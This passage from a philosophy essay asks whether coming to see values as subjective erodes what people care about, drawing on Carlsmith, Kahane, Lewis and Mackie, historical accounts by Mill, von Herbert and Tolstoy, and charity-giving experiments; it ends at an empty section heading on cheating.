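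Using Joe's idealised attitudes instead would be circular, because we need the procedure P to find out what they are. We could require only that Joe would approve of P after going through it, but brainwashing could also meet that requirement by making him approve of it.

Adding more checks leads to a regress. Someone might propose that a thing is valuable for Joe if ten copies of him would favour it after thinking for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why there should be ten copies rather than a hundred, and why nobody checks the copies' judgement.

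There may also be many galaxy Joes. The same person might end up with different values if he read the same books in a different order or met different friends. Carlsmith allows that the differences might disappear with enough reflection. Even if they didn't, hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats, so torturing cats would still be a mistake for him. This limited agreement may be enough for many decisions. But if half of Ana's idealised selves would love the forest and half would care only about people, the formula would not settle her question.

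Carlsmith's third problem, which he calls passivity, would remain even if the procedure were settled. If a person always tries to match a better self, that better self has nobody to match. Suppose a person should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and that she is already fully informed. Then she should do what she would do, but she intends to do what she should, so she learns nothing from the rule until she makes up her mind.

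Carlsmith concludes that people must partly decide what to value, often with only the knowledge they have now. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self. Carlsmith likes to imagine a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, and he takes its opinions seriously, but as advice.

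Charles Taylor would ask how a decision could make anything significant. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out answer, though he says such decisions differ from a hungry donkey's choice between two identical bales of hay, because the person isn't indifferent. Ana isn't indifferent, and if she decides to stand by the forest, it will be partly because of what she already feels about it. But she had hoped her idealised self could tell her whether she was right to care, and on Carlsmith's view no idealised self can settle that for her.

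### What a fully informed person would know about value

If subjectivism is true, a person with full information knows that it is, and this knowledge may change what she wants. Carlsmith wonders whether full information might always include ideas that ruin a person's values, and doubts that a subjectivist could tell such ideas from insights. He doesn't suggest that subjectivism might be one of these ruinous ideas, but one can infer from the formula that it could be, at least for people whose preferences are conditional on independent value, like the man who broke his yearly fast.

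Suppose Miriam wants three things for their own sake: to relieve pain, to advance scholarship and to honour the dead. Suppose also that numbers can represent how strongly she wants each. She would want to relieve pain whatever she came to believe about value. She wants the other two only on condition that they matter independently, which she now believes they do.

| What Miriam wants | Present weight | Does she want it only if it matters independently? | Weight when fully informed |
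|---|---:|---|---:|
| Relief of pain | 5 | No | 5 |
| Scholarship | 3 | Yes | 0 |
| Honouring the dead | 2 | Yes | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 5 |

Suppose she inherits some money and can either give it to a pain clinic or pay for an edition of her late teacher's letters, which would advance scholarship and honour the dead. If we add the weights, the edition scores 3 + 2 = 5, the same as the clinic, so at present she has no reason to prefer either. After P, the clinic still scores 5 but the edition scores 0.

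Rescaling the weights to add up to ten again would give relief of pain a weight of 10. But Miriam has only stopped caring about the other things, and she doesn't mind pain twice as much as before.

The result depends on her exact condition. Suppose she wanted to advance scholarship on the condition that it was valuable in some way, whether independently or not. Under the formula, scholarship is valuable for her if she would favour it when informed, but under her condition, she would favour it when informed if it was valuable. She would be consistent whether she kept favouring it, which would meet her condition, or stopped, which would leave it unmet. The formula doesn't determine which she should do. If her condition is that scholarship matters independently, she doesn't have this choice, because nothing she wants can give it independent value.

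A subjectivist who wants to save the edition could leave the truth of subjectivism out of P. Others have also asked for less than full information. As Sobel notes, Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination, and Miriam could imagine a scholar's life accurately without having any view about the source of its value. Brandt counted only information supported by the science of the day or by publicly available evidence, which might exclude a disputed philosophical theory. Bernard Williams's version would help less, because he required only that a person have no false beliefs, and if subjectivism is true, Miriam's belief that scholarship matters independently is false.

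Leaving the fact out looks like a way of getting the answer we want, which is what Enoch accused idealisers of doing. Sobel's defence of idealisation also seems to count against the omission. If the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart doesn't really want the marriage she would get, then Miriam, who would stop wanting scholarship if she knew the truth about it, doesn't really want scholarship as it is. The omission also can't help someone like Ana, who has already learned the fact and would have to defer to an idealised self who knew less about value than she does.

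Another response is to let Miriam's present preferences settle what is valuable for her. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, defends a view of this kind. He holds that only what people actually want for its own sake has authority, and that information corrects their choice of means. Miriam could still be wrong about whether the clinic relieves pain. But she could no longer discover that something she wants for its own sake would lose its appeal if she understood it better, and allowing for such discoveries was one of the main reasons for idealising.

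It may not save the edition either. Miriam's present wish is to advance scholarship if it matters independently. If subjectivism is true, that condition already fails, although she doesn't know it. To give scholarship a weight of 3, we would have to credit her with an unconditional wish that she has never had. (We could say that while she believes the condition holds, she simply wants to advance scholarship. But then its value for her would last only as long as her mistake.)

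A subjectivist could instead accept that the edition has no value for Miriam beyond any pain it might relieve. On the formula it never had any, so the years she has given to scholarship were largely wasted. This conclusion is harsh, and it means that the undermining worry is right about half of what she cares about. Railton's version of the theory might soften the practical advice. The informed Miriam could want her uninformed self to finish the letters, because abandoning them would make her miserable. But her only reason would be to spare Miriam pain, which isn't why Miriam wants to finish them.

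Accepting the loss still seems the best of these responses. It requires no special exemption for an inconvenient fact, and it doesn't give Miriam a preference she lacks. It also leaves her with something of value, since her desire to relieve pain is unconditional. The loss may also be smaller than in the table. Part of her interest in scholarship may have been simply a love of reading old letters, which she mistook for respect for something independent of her. If that part had a weight of 1, she would keep 6 of the 10. She might also come to want new things, or want the old ones in a new way.

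### Whether it still deserves to be called value

Miriam's condition mentions independent value, but most people have never decided how independent value would have to be. Lewis faced a version of this difficulty. On his theory, what counts as a value depends on what "we" are disposed to value, and people may differ. He thought that someone who calls a thing a value makes several claims at once and waits to see which she can keep. She may mean that all human beings would be disposed to value it. If that is false, she can narrow the claim to nearly everyone, or to the people she is talking to, or in the end to herself.

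In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) describes this failure of people's responses to converge as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. These theories also seem to make value depend on what human beings happen to be like. If we had been disposed to value seasickness, it seems it would have been a value. A theorist can avoid this conclusion by defining value by our actual dispositions, but Lewis thought this only made the worry harder to express.

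Lewis therefore asked whether anything that depends on our dispositions deserves the name "value". Strictly speaking, he thought, it may not. Ordinary people may assume that values could not have been different, and if nothing meets that requirement, Mackie was right that there are no genuine values. Loosely speaking, we can give the name to whatever comes closest to deserving it, and then there are plenty of values. Similarly, people still say that things happen at the same time, even though physicists discovered that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. Lewis thought it was largely a matter of temperament whether to announce that there are no values or to say calmly that values are not quite what we supposed. He preferred the latter.

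Lewis's looser use of the word "value" might save some of what Miriam cares about. If she finds that she only needed scholarship to be something that people like her would value on reflection, she can accept subjectivism and still pay for her teacher's letters. But if she needed it to matter whatever anyone was disposed to value, the looser use won't help her.

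## What the psychology of valuing predicts

Lewis left it to temperament whether to say that there are no values or that values are not quite what we supposed, but the choice may greatly affect what a person goes on to care about. If Ana concludes that the forest's survival isn't valuable after all, she may well stop caring about it, even if she has no reason to stop. It is much less clear that her concern will change if she concludes only that its value has a different source than she thought.

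Kahane makes the most detailed prediction in this area. It is about nihilism, so whether it applies to Ana depends on how his argument works.

### Why concern might fade

Kahane asks what would happen to people who came to believe, without reservation, that nothing matters. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These people will go on as before only if their present concerns survive the new belief.
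2. To believe in nihilism is to believe that all one's earlier beliefs about what is good or bad were false.
3. People who come to believe this will lose those earlier beliefs.
4. What people care about normally varies with what they think is valuable.
5. So when someone cared about a thing because she thought it valuable, and now thinks it worthless, she normally stops caring about it.

It follows that people who come to believe in nihilism will probably stop caring about most, or at least many, of the things they now think valuable, so they are very unlikely to go on as before.

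The third step may look too strong, because people often have inconsistent beliefs. Kahane replies that this is usually because they have forgotten something or failed to notice a conflict. If we persuade a man that there never were any witches, we expect him to stop believing that Sarah Good, a woman accused at Salem, was a witch. If he still calls her one, we will conclude that we haven't persuaded him. The conflict between "nothing matters" and "suffering matters" would be at least as hard to overlook. The argument also needs only the weaker claim that a person would lose many of their evaluative beliefs.

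The fourth step leaves open whether people care about things because they think them valuable or think them valuable because they care. Kahane assumes that ordinary beliefs about value are beliefs about objective value, and describes two ways such beliefs could support concern. Ana's belief that the forest is valuable might produce her concern directly. Or she might have a general desire for whatever is valuable, and care about the forest because she believes it is valuable, much as a man who wants to eat healthily starts eating lentils when he hears that they are good for him. Either way, her concern would fade if she lost the belief.

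Kahane expects people to go on avoiding pain, hunger and cold and enjoying sensory pleasures, because these drives don't depend on sophisticated beliefs. He doesn't expect moral principles, long-term plans or personal projects to last, and he compares their loss to death. The effects would be even worse if, as some philosophers think, people can desire only what they take to be good. He mentions brain-damaged patients who can answer questions and don't seem sad, but who have no plans or wishes and sit motionless for long periods. These patients show that a person can remain conscious without continuing to deliberate and act, but he doesn't claim that a philosophical argument would do this to anyone.

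The argument is weakest where it moves from losing one value to losing all of them. A man who decides that bird-watching is pointless may give it up partly because gardening now seems a better use of his Saturdays. If he thought gardening, bird-watching and staying in bed were all equally worthless, nothing would draw him away from bird-watching. Kahane finds it hard to see why what is true of particular beliefs about value shouldn't be true of all of them together, but the lack of a better alternative is one possible reason.

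People may also care about some things before they believe those things are valuable. If Frankfurt was right about parents, they think their children are important because they love them, so they could lose that belief and still love them. Kahane's prediction would then apply more to careers, causes and hobbies than to families.

### Why despair would make no sense

People usually fear that believing in nihilism would make them miserable, as it did Hare's Swiss guest. Kahane thinks this misery involves a contradiction. To despair at something is normally to respond to it as bad, but if nothing is good or bad, it can't be bad that nothing matters. And if there are no reasons to do or feel anything, there is no reason to despair or to end one's life. Nagel suggested that we approach our absurd lives with irony, but Kahane points out that nihilism gives us no reason for that either.

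A belief might still cause despair without justifying it. Kahane thinks this is possible, just as a belief could in principle cause hiccups, but he doesn't expect it, because people despair at things that are bad or seem bad. Depressed people do sometimes feel that nothing matters, but their depression causes the thought.

He may be too confident about this. An engineer who has worked for years on a machine can be miserable when she learns that it could never have worked. Her disappointed hope is enough to make her miserable, even if she doesn't think the laws of physics are bad. Someone who had hoped that her life's work mattered objectively could be miserable about nihilism in the same way. If the rest of the argument is right, though, that hope would probably fade along with her other concerns, and she would end up indifferent.

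### Predictions that people would carry on

Other philosophers have expected much less to change. Nagel wrote that people go on the same way even when they are convinced their reasons have run out. Colin McGinn, reviewing one of Nagel's books, thought our desires were "resilient enough to take care of themselves".

Kahane grants that carrying on would involve no contradiction. But he says that to predict people will carry on, we would have to suppose that their beliefs about value make no significant difference to what they care about, which is very hard to believe. Nagel and McGinn could defend the more modest claim that a belief may be needed to start a concern but not to keep it going. A man who took up running because he thought it would lengthen his life may keep running after he learns that it won't, because by then he enjoys it and his friends run too.

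They could also point to the philosophers who deny that anything is right or wrong and who seem to live much as other people do. Kahane has three answers:

- Most of these philosophers deny only moral value, so they still think that some things matter.
- A person can sincerely assert a radical view without really believing it.
- Someone whose conversion to nihilism left her unable to get out of bed would be unlikely to report this in an academic journal.

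These are good reasons not to conclude much from the lives of published philosophers. But he could also use the second answer to dismiss almost any counterexample to his own prediction.

In *Inventing Right and Wrong*, Mackie granted that people's concerns could logically continue unchanged whether or not there were objective values. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Ethics Quotes*, he explained why people may still care less, at least for a time, when they stop believing in such values. Such people had given their concerns "a fictitious external authority". They associated caring about a thing so closely with its being objectively valuable that when they gave up the belief, they seemed to lose the concern too. If this explanation is right, people who never made the association should be unaffected, and those who did might regain their concern, since associations can weaken with time.

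Mackie said there was no good reason to abandon our concerns. Kahane objects that Mackie was not entitled to say this if he meant that we should keep them, because if there are no practical reasons, there are none for keeping concerns either. But Mackie may not have been a nihilist. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* interprets him as holding that moral values exist, but only as subjective values that depend on our desires, goals and decisions. On that reading, his advice is consistent. His prediction would also bear more directly on Ana than Kahane's does, because he would be predicting what happens to people who replace objective values with subjective ones.

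The philosopher Jonas Olson thinks that people who reject morality in the seminar room can and should keep their moral beliefs outside it, because those beliefs are useful. He expects emotion to help, so that a philosopher who sees hooligans setting fire to a cat will believe they are doing wrong, even after rejecting morality in a seminar that morning.

Kahane replies that a nihilist can't justify keeping her beliefs by their usefulness, since she thinks that usefulness gives her no reasons. And if the philosopher in the street can't help judging that the hooligans are doing wrong, he should conclude that some acts are wrong after all. If he becomes a sceptic again when the memory fades, he is alternating between two views rather than holding both at once. Kahane also doubts that anyone could accept nihilism only in the seminar room. A seminar on morality need not contain anything cruel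 or kind, but even there a nihilist must think that it doesn't matter whether his argument is sound or when he goes home.

This last point is a good objection to someone who wants to accept nihilism only while doing philosophy. The point about alternation helps Olson more than it hurts him. If people's moral beliefs return whenever they meet cruelty, they will have those beliefs when they need to act on them, and their lives may look much the same from outside.

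### From nihilism to subjectivism

Lena and Karl both give money to Ana's conservation fund. They want the forest to survive for its own sake, and until recently they thought that its survival was objectively valuable. Now they are convinced that nothing is. They disagree on only one point: Lena thinks that a thing can matter by mattering to people, while Karl thinks that for a thing to matter is for it to matter objectively. Kahane's argument gives different results for each of them.

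| Step | Lena | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Were all her or his beliefs about what is good or bad false? | No. The forest's survival is good, though she was wrong about why. | Yes. |
| Which beliefs go? | Her belief that the forest's value is independent of what people want | His belief that the forest's survival is good, and every belief like it |
| Does concern normally vary with belief about value? | Yes | Yes |
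| What does she or he now think worthless? | Nothing that she didn't think worthless before | Everything |
| What does the argument predict? | No general loss of concern | Loss of most, or at least many, concerns |

The argument therefore doesn't predict that subjectivists will stop caring. Lena accepts that concern follows belief about value, but she still believes that the forest's survival is good, so she should go on caring about it. A review of Olson's *Moral Error Theory* distinguishes two kinds of error theory. On a standard error theory, all the judgements in some area are untrue, which is now Karl's view of value. On a moderate one, people's thinking contains systematic error, but it doesn't follow that all their judgements are untrue. The moderate kind fits Lena, who was mistaken about the source of value but right that the forest's survival is good.

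The prediction is the same whether or not Lena is right. If Karl has correctly understood what people mean by "matters", then Lena's belief that the forest matters is false, but a false belief can sustain a concern as well as a true one.

Few people are as certain as Lena and Karl. Kahane thinks that even a strong suspicion that nothing matters would weaken a person's concerns, though much less than belief would. Suppose Lena is 90 per cent sure that nothing matters objectively, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Karl is right about what mattering is. If the two questions are independent, she should put the chance that nothing matters at all at 27 per cent (0.9 × 0.3). If Karl is also 90 per cent sure that nothing matters objectively, and has no doubts about his view of mattering, he should put it at 90 per cent. So a hesitant subjectivist might lose some of her concern, and lose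 more if she takes Karl's view more seriously.

Lena could also lose concerns for reasons unrelated to this argument. If some of her wishes are like that of the man who broke his fast, she will lose them even though she doesn't think everything is worthless. Her values may also become less stable. When she believed the forest's value was independent of her, a month of indifference would not have changed her mind, and the belief might have revived her concern. If she now thinks its value depends on what she presently wants, a month of indifference would remove her belief along with her concern. (She could avoid this by counting other people's preferences, or the ones she would have after a rest.) This suggests that subjectivism might do little to a person's values at first but make it harder to regain them after a period of indifference.

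The argument that despair makes no sense doesn't apply to Lena either. She thinks things can be bad because people don't want them. If she strongly wanted the forest to have independent value, she can consistently think it is bad for her that it doesn't. So a subjectivist may have less reason than a nihilist to fear losing her concerns, but she has better grounds for being upset.

Karl might also change his mind. Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge suggest that people who came to believe in nihilism would still want to deliberate about what to do, and so would start using words such as "good" to express their own attitudes. Kahane doubts that people would go on deliberating, and adds that even if they did, they could go on as before only if their old concerns had survived. If Karl comes round to Lena's view next week, he will probably still want the forest to survive and can call its survival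 valuable again. If he comes round only after his concern has gone, he will have no wish of his own for its value to rest on.

This gives a subjectivist a reason to be careful about adopting Karl's view. Kahane argues that we have practical reasons to avoid believing in nihilism, and even to avoid finding out whether it is true. If nothing matters, we lose nothing by failing to realise it. If some things matter objectively, a person who wrongly believes in nihilism may stop responding to them. His argument also applies if subjectivism is true, because someone who wrongly moved from subjectivism to nihilism could lose interest in the things that now matter to her.

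### What would count against each prediction

Philosophers can show without collecting data that a prediction depends on an assumption its supporters haven't noticed, as Kahane does with Nagel and McGinn, or that a prediction about Karl doesn't apply to Lena. But they need data to find out how closely concern follows belief when all of a person's evaluative beliefs change at once, how long the effects last, and how many people think about mattering as Karl does. Kahane calls the effects of believing in nihilism partly an empirical question, and any of the predictions could be wrong.

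| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Kahane: people who believe that nothing matters lose most or many of their concerns. | People who really believe it keep up their careers, causes and hobbies for years. |
| Nagel and McGinn: people go on as before. | People who weren't depressed beforehand come to believe that nothing matters and then drop their projects. |
| Mackie: concern can decay in people who had given it an external authority. | People who never thought values were objective lose just as much concern. |
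| Olson: moral beliefs return outside the seminar room. | Philosophers who reject morality see someone being cruel and don't come to believe that it is wrong. |
| Subjectivists keep their concerns unless they think that mattering has to be objective. | People like Lena lose as much concern as people like Karl. |

The last of these comparisons matters most for Ana, but it would be difficult to make. Researchers would have to know what participants think mattering is before the participants hear any argument about it, and many people have no settled opinion. They would also need a way to tell whether someone believes the conclusion that doesn't rely on whether she stops caring. Otherwise they could dismiss anyone who still cared as not really believing it, and Kahane's prediction could never fail. Reading a sceptical essay for ten minutes in an experiment may change people's answers on a questionnaire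 without changing what they believe. And when a person reports both that nothing matters and that she has lost interest in her work, researchers need to know which came first, since depression can produce both.

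## First-person reports of losing the sense that things matter

Lena and Karl are invented, but several real people have described losing the sense that things matter, and a few have accepted that values are subjective without losing it. Their accounts show that the loss happens and what it is like, but not how common it is, because a person who stopped caring about everything might never write about it, and a person who noticed no change would have little to write about. The accounts are also weak evidence about causes, since people usually work out afterwards why they stopped caring. The order of events is better evidence, where the writer recorded it.

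### Mill's question

At fifteen, John Stuart Mill read Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, and decided to become a reformer of the world. He writes in his *Autobiography* that he staked all his happiness on this aim and congratulated himself on having chosen one he could never fully achieve. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he fell into "a dull state of nerves" and stopped enjoying things he usually enjoyed. In this mood he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at that instant. He realised that he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for.

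Mill's low mood came before his question, so the question can't have caused it, though it may have deepened and prolonged it. Unlike Ana, he was asking whether success would make him happy, and he says he never doubted that happiness was the purpose of life. Ana could discover that the forest's survival would bring her no joy and still want it to survive.

Mill's concern faded while his beliefs about value stayed much the same. He was still convinced that caring about other people and mankind as a whole was the surest source of happiness, but this conviction didn't make him care. Kahane says only that concern *normally* follows belief about value, so a single exception during Mill's depression doesn't refute him. But the case suggests that if Ana's concern faded, regaining her belief in independent value might not restore it.

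Mill's own explanation comes close to the undermining worry. His father had taught him that all moral feelings result from association, and that teachers use praise, blame, reward and punishment to attach pleasure to some things and pain to others. Mill now thought that such attachments were artificial and that the habit of analysis wore them away. He thought analysis strengthens the association between a cause and its effect, because it finds a real connection in nature, but weakens our love of the public good, because it finds only an association that our upbringing produced. He thought his education had made him analytical before his attachments were strong enough to survive analysis.

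Mill's theory of association is about what caused his values, not what makes things valuable, and it doesn't explain his crisis very well. He had believed it for years while working happily for reform, and he recovered without giving up either the theory or the habit of analysis. Within about six months, he read the passage in the French writer Marmontel's memoirs where Marmontel's father dies and the boy resolves to be everything to his family. Mill wept, and stopped thinking that all feeling was dead in him.

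John Stuart Mill had several relapses, some lasting many months. In his worst period he had read Byron, which made him feel worse because Byron's state of mind was too much like his own. In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems convinced him that there was lasting happiness in quiet contemplation. He decided that people who also cultivate their feelings have nothing to fear from analysis. His depression gradually ended for good, although nobody had given him an argument that reform was worthwhile.

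During the crisis his conduct changed much less than his feelings. He kept doing his usual work out of habit and even gave speeches at a debating society, though he later remembered almost nothing about his time there that year. Anyone who judged how much he cared by what he did could easily have missed the change.

Mill suspected that many other people had been through something similar. He thought his education had given a common experience "a special character, which made it seem the natural effect of causes" that time could hardly remove. If so, philosophy may have shaped how he explained his depression without causing it.

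### Maria von Herbert's letters

Maria von Herbert was a 22-year-old Austrian who had studied Kant's philosophy closely. *Duty and Desolation* (Langton, 1992) translates parts of her letters to Kant. In the first, from August 1791, she says that the man she loved stopped loving her after she admitted to a long deception, and that everything else seems worthless beside what she has lost. Kant's writings had persuaded her that ending her life would be wrong. She had also read about the categorical imperative, his principle that binds people whatever they want, but she says it "doesn't help a bit".

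Kant drafted a long reply about the difference between lying and keeping silent, and said little about her despair. She wrote again in January 1793. By then the man had offered her close friendship again, but she saw no point in it. She felt a "vast emptiness" inside and around her and had given up studying the sciences and the arts. She still did what morality required and found it too easy, because nothing tempted her to do otherwise. She mentioned poor health that had begun around the time of her first letter.

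According to Bol's *Themes in von Herbert's letters to Kant*, von Herbert wrote Kant three letters in all, and he did not answer the last two. The third dates from early 1794. She died by suicide in 1803, and the letters can't show what she thought or felt in the years between.

Kahane mentions von Herbert when he describes people's dread of nihilism, and takes Langton to be describing someone who came to believe that nothing has value. But Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, writes that von Herbert did not value other things or herself, and a person can fail to value something she believes is valuable. Langton leaves open whether the cause was von Herbert's love affair, the restrictions Austrian society placed on women, or philosophy's failure to give her life a point.

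The letters show no sign that von Herbert thought morality depended on what she wanted. In 1793 she wrote that her conception of morality gave her a decisive answer to every question except whether she might end her life. So she had what Ana misses, a standard that was binding whatever she wanted. She obeyed it, but it did not make anything attractive to her. Langton concludes that a moral life without inclinations is empty, and thinks Kant was wrong to say that every rational being must wish to be free of them. Bol likewise reads the letters as an early criticism of Kant's moral philosophy.

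After a mutual friend told Kant that von Herbert had "capsized on the reef of romantic love", he sent her letters as a warning to a young woman he knew, describing von Herbert as mentally deranged. Langton objects that he had begun to treat her thoughts as symptoms. Her grief and illness give us reason to doubt that philosophy caused her emptiness, but they don't justify dismissing what she wrote about duty.

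### Tolstoy's "What for?"

Tolstoy writes in *A Confession* that his crisis began when he was fortunate in every way. He was not yet fifty, famous, happily married and the owner of a growing estate. He could keep up with the peasants at mowing and do mental work for eight or ten hours at a stretch. But while he was planning improvements to the estate, questions would suddenly occur to him. He would have 6,000 desyatinas of land (about 16,000 acres) and 300 horses, and what then? He might become more famous than Gogol or Shakespeare, and what of it?

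At first these moments passed, and he assumed he could find the answers whenever he had time. But the questions came back more and more often, until he felt he could do nothing without knowing why he was doing it. He concluded that life was meaningless, because death would destroy him and everyone he loved, and people would eventually forget his work. He could no longer think of any wish that would be reasonable to fulfil. His family and his writing stopped giving him pleasure, and he took precautions because he was afraid he would kill himself.

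Tolstoy's questions may have produced his despair, but his account doesn't show that they did. He reports feeling lost and dejected from when the questions first came. About fifteen years earlier, running schools and a magazine had worn him out. He fell ill, "mentally rather than physically", and went to live on the steppe to recover. He thought he might have reached the same despair then if he had not married. He insisted that he was sound in mind and body during the later crisis, but someone can be strong and hard-working and still be depressed.

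Tolstoy's beliefs also differed from Ana's. He was troubled because nothing lasts, while she is troubled because the forest's value comes from people's wants. Even if the forest had value independently of anyone's wants, it would disappear one day, and Tolstoy could still ask what would come of saving it. A subjectivist, meanwhile, can think that something matters even if it doesn't last forever. Still, Tolstoy describes Ana's fear well. He sometimes felt something like a desire, but in sober moments he took it for "a habit left by former wishes".

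Tolstoy also says that if he had simply understood that life had no meaning, he could have borne it quietly, like a man living in a wood that he knows has no way out. Instead he was like someone lost in a wood who rushes about looking for the road. This fits Kahane's view that despair makes no sense for a person convinced that nothing matters, since Tolstoy still hoped that something did.

Tolstoy's crisis lasted for years. He looked for an answer in the natural sciences and in philosophy and found none. He then turned from his own wealthy circle to the labouring people and the meaning they gave to life, and eventually found his answer in religious faith. His recovery was unsteady. When he thought that there was no God, he felt his life coming to a standstill again, and then he would return to the conclusion that he could not have come into the world without any reason or meaning.

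Tolstoy's belief and his will to live changed together more than once, which is the best evidence in any of the accounts that concern can depend on belief. But his mood may have been changing his belief, since it is easier to believe that life has a meaning when one wants to live.

Tolstoy tells a story that shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of such a change. On a hunting trip, a man of twenty-six, whom he calls S., knelt to pray before going to sleep, as he had done since childhood. His elder brother watched him and said, "So you still do that?" S. stopped praying and going to church, and thirty years later he had not started again. Tolstoy compares the remark to a finger pushing a wall that was about to fall under its own weight, because he thinks S. had lost his faith long before. Similarly, someone who gives up a cause after reading an argument for subjectivism may sincerely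 blame the argument when she had already stopped caring.

Hare's Swiss guest is a clearer case of the idea coming first, since he was cheerful until he read Camus. However, the only surviving account of him is Hare's.

### People who carried on

The philosopher Bertrand Russell believed for most of his life that ethical values are subjective. From 1913, with some wavering, he thought that judgements about what is good in itself are neither true nor false. In his later version of this view, calling a thing good expresses a wish that everyone desired it. Ana would then state no fact at all when she calls the forest's survival good, not even one that depends on people's attitudes, so the view is not quite subjectivism. But Russell, like Ana, had stopped believing that things have value regardless of what anyone wants.

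Russell did not like the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* quotes his admission that he could not refute the arguments for it, yet could not believe that wanton cruelty was wrong only because he disliked it. When he thought about the philosophy of moral judgements he felt "impelled in two opposite directions", but he said he had "no difficulty in practical moral judgments". He wrote a great deal about war, marriage and women's rights, and was quite sure that people ought to work for world government.

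Russell therefore held something close to Ana's view for decades and reported no loss of concern. Kahane could answer that Russell never fully believed it, and Russell's remarks about cruelty support that answer. But if a person can accept the arguments for a theory and still be unable to believe it when he thinks about cruelty, the arguments may affect his values less than Ana fears, which is close to what Olson predicted.

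Russell's concern may have affected his choice of theory. In 1922 he briefly held that all moral judgements are false, then returned to his earlier view. Pigden, in *Bertrand Russell*, suggests that Russell may have disliked the thought of being a professional hypocrite, a moralist who believed that everything he preached was false. Pigden also finds serious faults in the 1922 theory, so Russell had other reasons to drop it.

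One contributor to an online forum described something between Russell's experience and Tolstoy's. The contributor no longer believed that anything matters objectively, or that they would exist for ever, but noticed that they assumed both whenever they cared about something or made a choice. They suspected that they wouldn't care if they were more rational. Driving home in traffic, they would be thinking happily about the other drivers, civilisation and the evening ahead. Then the contributor would remember death, and the importance they had given to their own life would stop making sense. They never resolved the conflict, but after a while they would forget about it and go back to what they were doing, and they still ate when they were hungry.

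Here the writer attributes the trouble to the belief, and the discomfort comes and goes while conduct hardly changes. The writer doesn't say how long this had been going on. Another contributor saw no problem, since people simply value what they value, and proposed a test. If the writer's values depended on the false ideas, they should weaken as the writer stopped believing those ideas. The writer reported discomfort but no general weakening. Perhaps the values didn't depend on the ideas, or perhaps the writer stopped believing the ideas only while thinking about them, and believed them again a few minutes later. The second explanation would make the writer much like Olson's philosopher, who rejects morality only in the seminar room.

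Parfit never reported a loss of this kind, because he never gave up his belief in irreducible normative truths. When he wrote that he would have wasted much of his life if there were none, he was judging what his work would have been worth. The remark is better evidence of how much he thought depended on the belief than of what he would have felt or done without it. He might have stopped work, or carried on and occasionally felt uneasy about it, like the forum writer. People can be badly wrong about whether their concerns will last, as Mill was when he congratulated himself on having an aim he could never exhaust.

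## Experiments and surveys on belief about values

Researchers can test whether a claim about values changes behavior by deciding who hears which claim and comparing how the groups then act. A difference between the groups is better evidence of a claim's effect than Mill's and Tolstoy's own explanations of why they had stopped caring. Two pairs of psychologists in the United States have run such experiments on morality, one measuring gifts to charity and the other measuring cheating.

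### Giving to charity

Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, tested whether a reminder of moral realism makes people give more to charity. Durwin stood near subway stations in greater Boston, collecting for a charity that helps poor children, and 138 people stopped to talk to him. He asked one group whether they agreed that some things are "just morally right or wrong", wherever in the world a person comes from. He asked a second group whether culture and upbringing shape our morals and values, so that there are "no absolute right answers to any moral questions". A control group heard neither question. Everyone then heard the same presentation about the charity and a request for money.

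The second experiment took place online. Young and Durwin paid 200 people 11 cents each to say how much they would consider giving, up to $20, to a charity of their choice. The donations were hypothetical. The realist question was the same as before, but the antirealist one now ended with the claim that it is up to each person to discover "his or her own moral truths". The control group answered a question about whether online studies are useful.

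| Group | Gave on the street | Average amount online | Would give something online |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Realist question | 23 of 46 (50%) | $9.86 | 59 of 74 (80%) |
| Antirealist question | 11 of 45 (24%) | $7.32 | 52 of 58 (90%) |
| Control | 11 of 47 (23%) | $6.17 | 53 of 59 (90%) |

(Young and Durwin say only that realism doubled the rate of giving on the street, but their test statistics imply these numbers of donors.)

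The realist question had a large effect in the street experiment. Online, the realist group's average was about 0.35 standard deviations above the antirealist group's and about 0.5 above the control group's. The realist question raised the online average because more people said they would give the full $20, but it didn't increase the number who would give something.

If people care less when they stop believing in objective values, those who heard the antirealist question should have given less than the control group. They gave about as often as the control group on the street and offered slightly more online. But the street groups were small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 16 percentage points below the control group to 18 points above it. The antirealist question could therefore have cut street giving by more than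 half without the experiment detecting it. The online result is more informative, since its interval runs from about $1.10 below the control group to $3.40 above it.

Perhaps the antirealist question made no difference because most people already held the view it suggested. In that case, only the realist question could have changed anyone's mind, and nobody lost a belief in objective value. Young and Durwin didn't measure what people believed beforehand, because asking would have brought both views to mind. They mention a finding by the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley that people are more likely to treat the wrongness of harming someone as objective than the goodness of helping. So a reminder of realism may have had a greater effect on charity than it would have had on cruelty.

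It isn't clear that either question changed anyone's beliefs. All but one of the people on the street said yes to the question they heard, as did 195 of the 200 online. Young and Durwin worded the questions so that almost everyone could agree, because they thought most people accept parts of both views. Each question was therefore more a reminder than an argument. Ana, by contrast, has given up a view she used to hold.

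The street experiment also had weaknesses. Durwin assigned people to the groups in sequence rather than at random. He knew the hypothesis and which question he had asked, and he kept trying to persuade people who at first refused to give, so he could have unintentionally been a little more persuasive with one group. Young and Durwin report the same basic pattern with canvassers who didn't know the hypothesis, which makes this less likely.

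Even if the effect is real, the idea of objectivity may not have produced it. Young and Durwin suggest that the realist question may have made people more conscious of how they measure up morally, or more connected to strangers who share the same morality. The second explanation would apply equally to a subjectivist who thinks that nearly everyone wants children to have enough to eat. The antirealist question also combines a claim about what caused our values, which an objectivist can accept, with a claim that moral questions have no right answers, which a subjectivist can reject.

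### Cheating and petty theft

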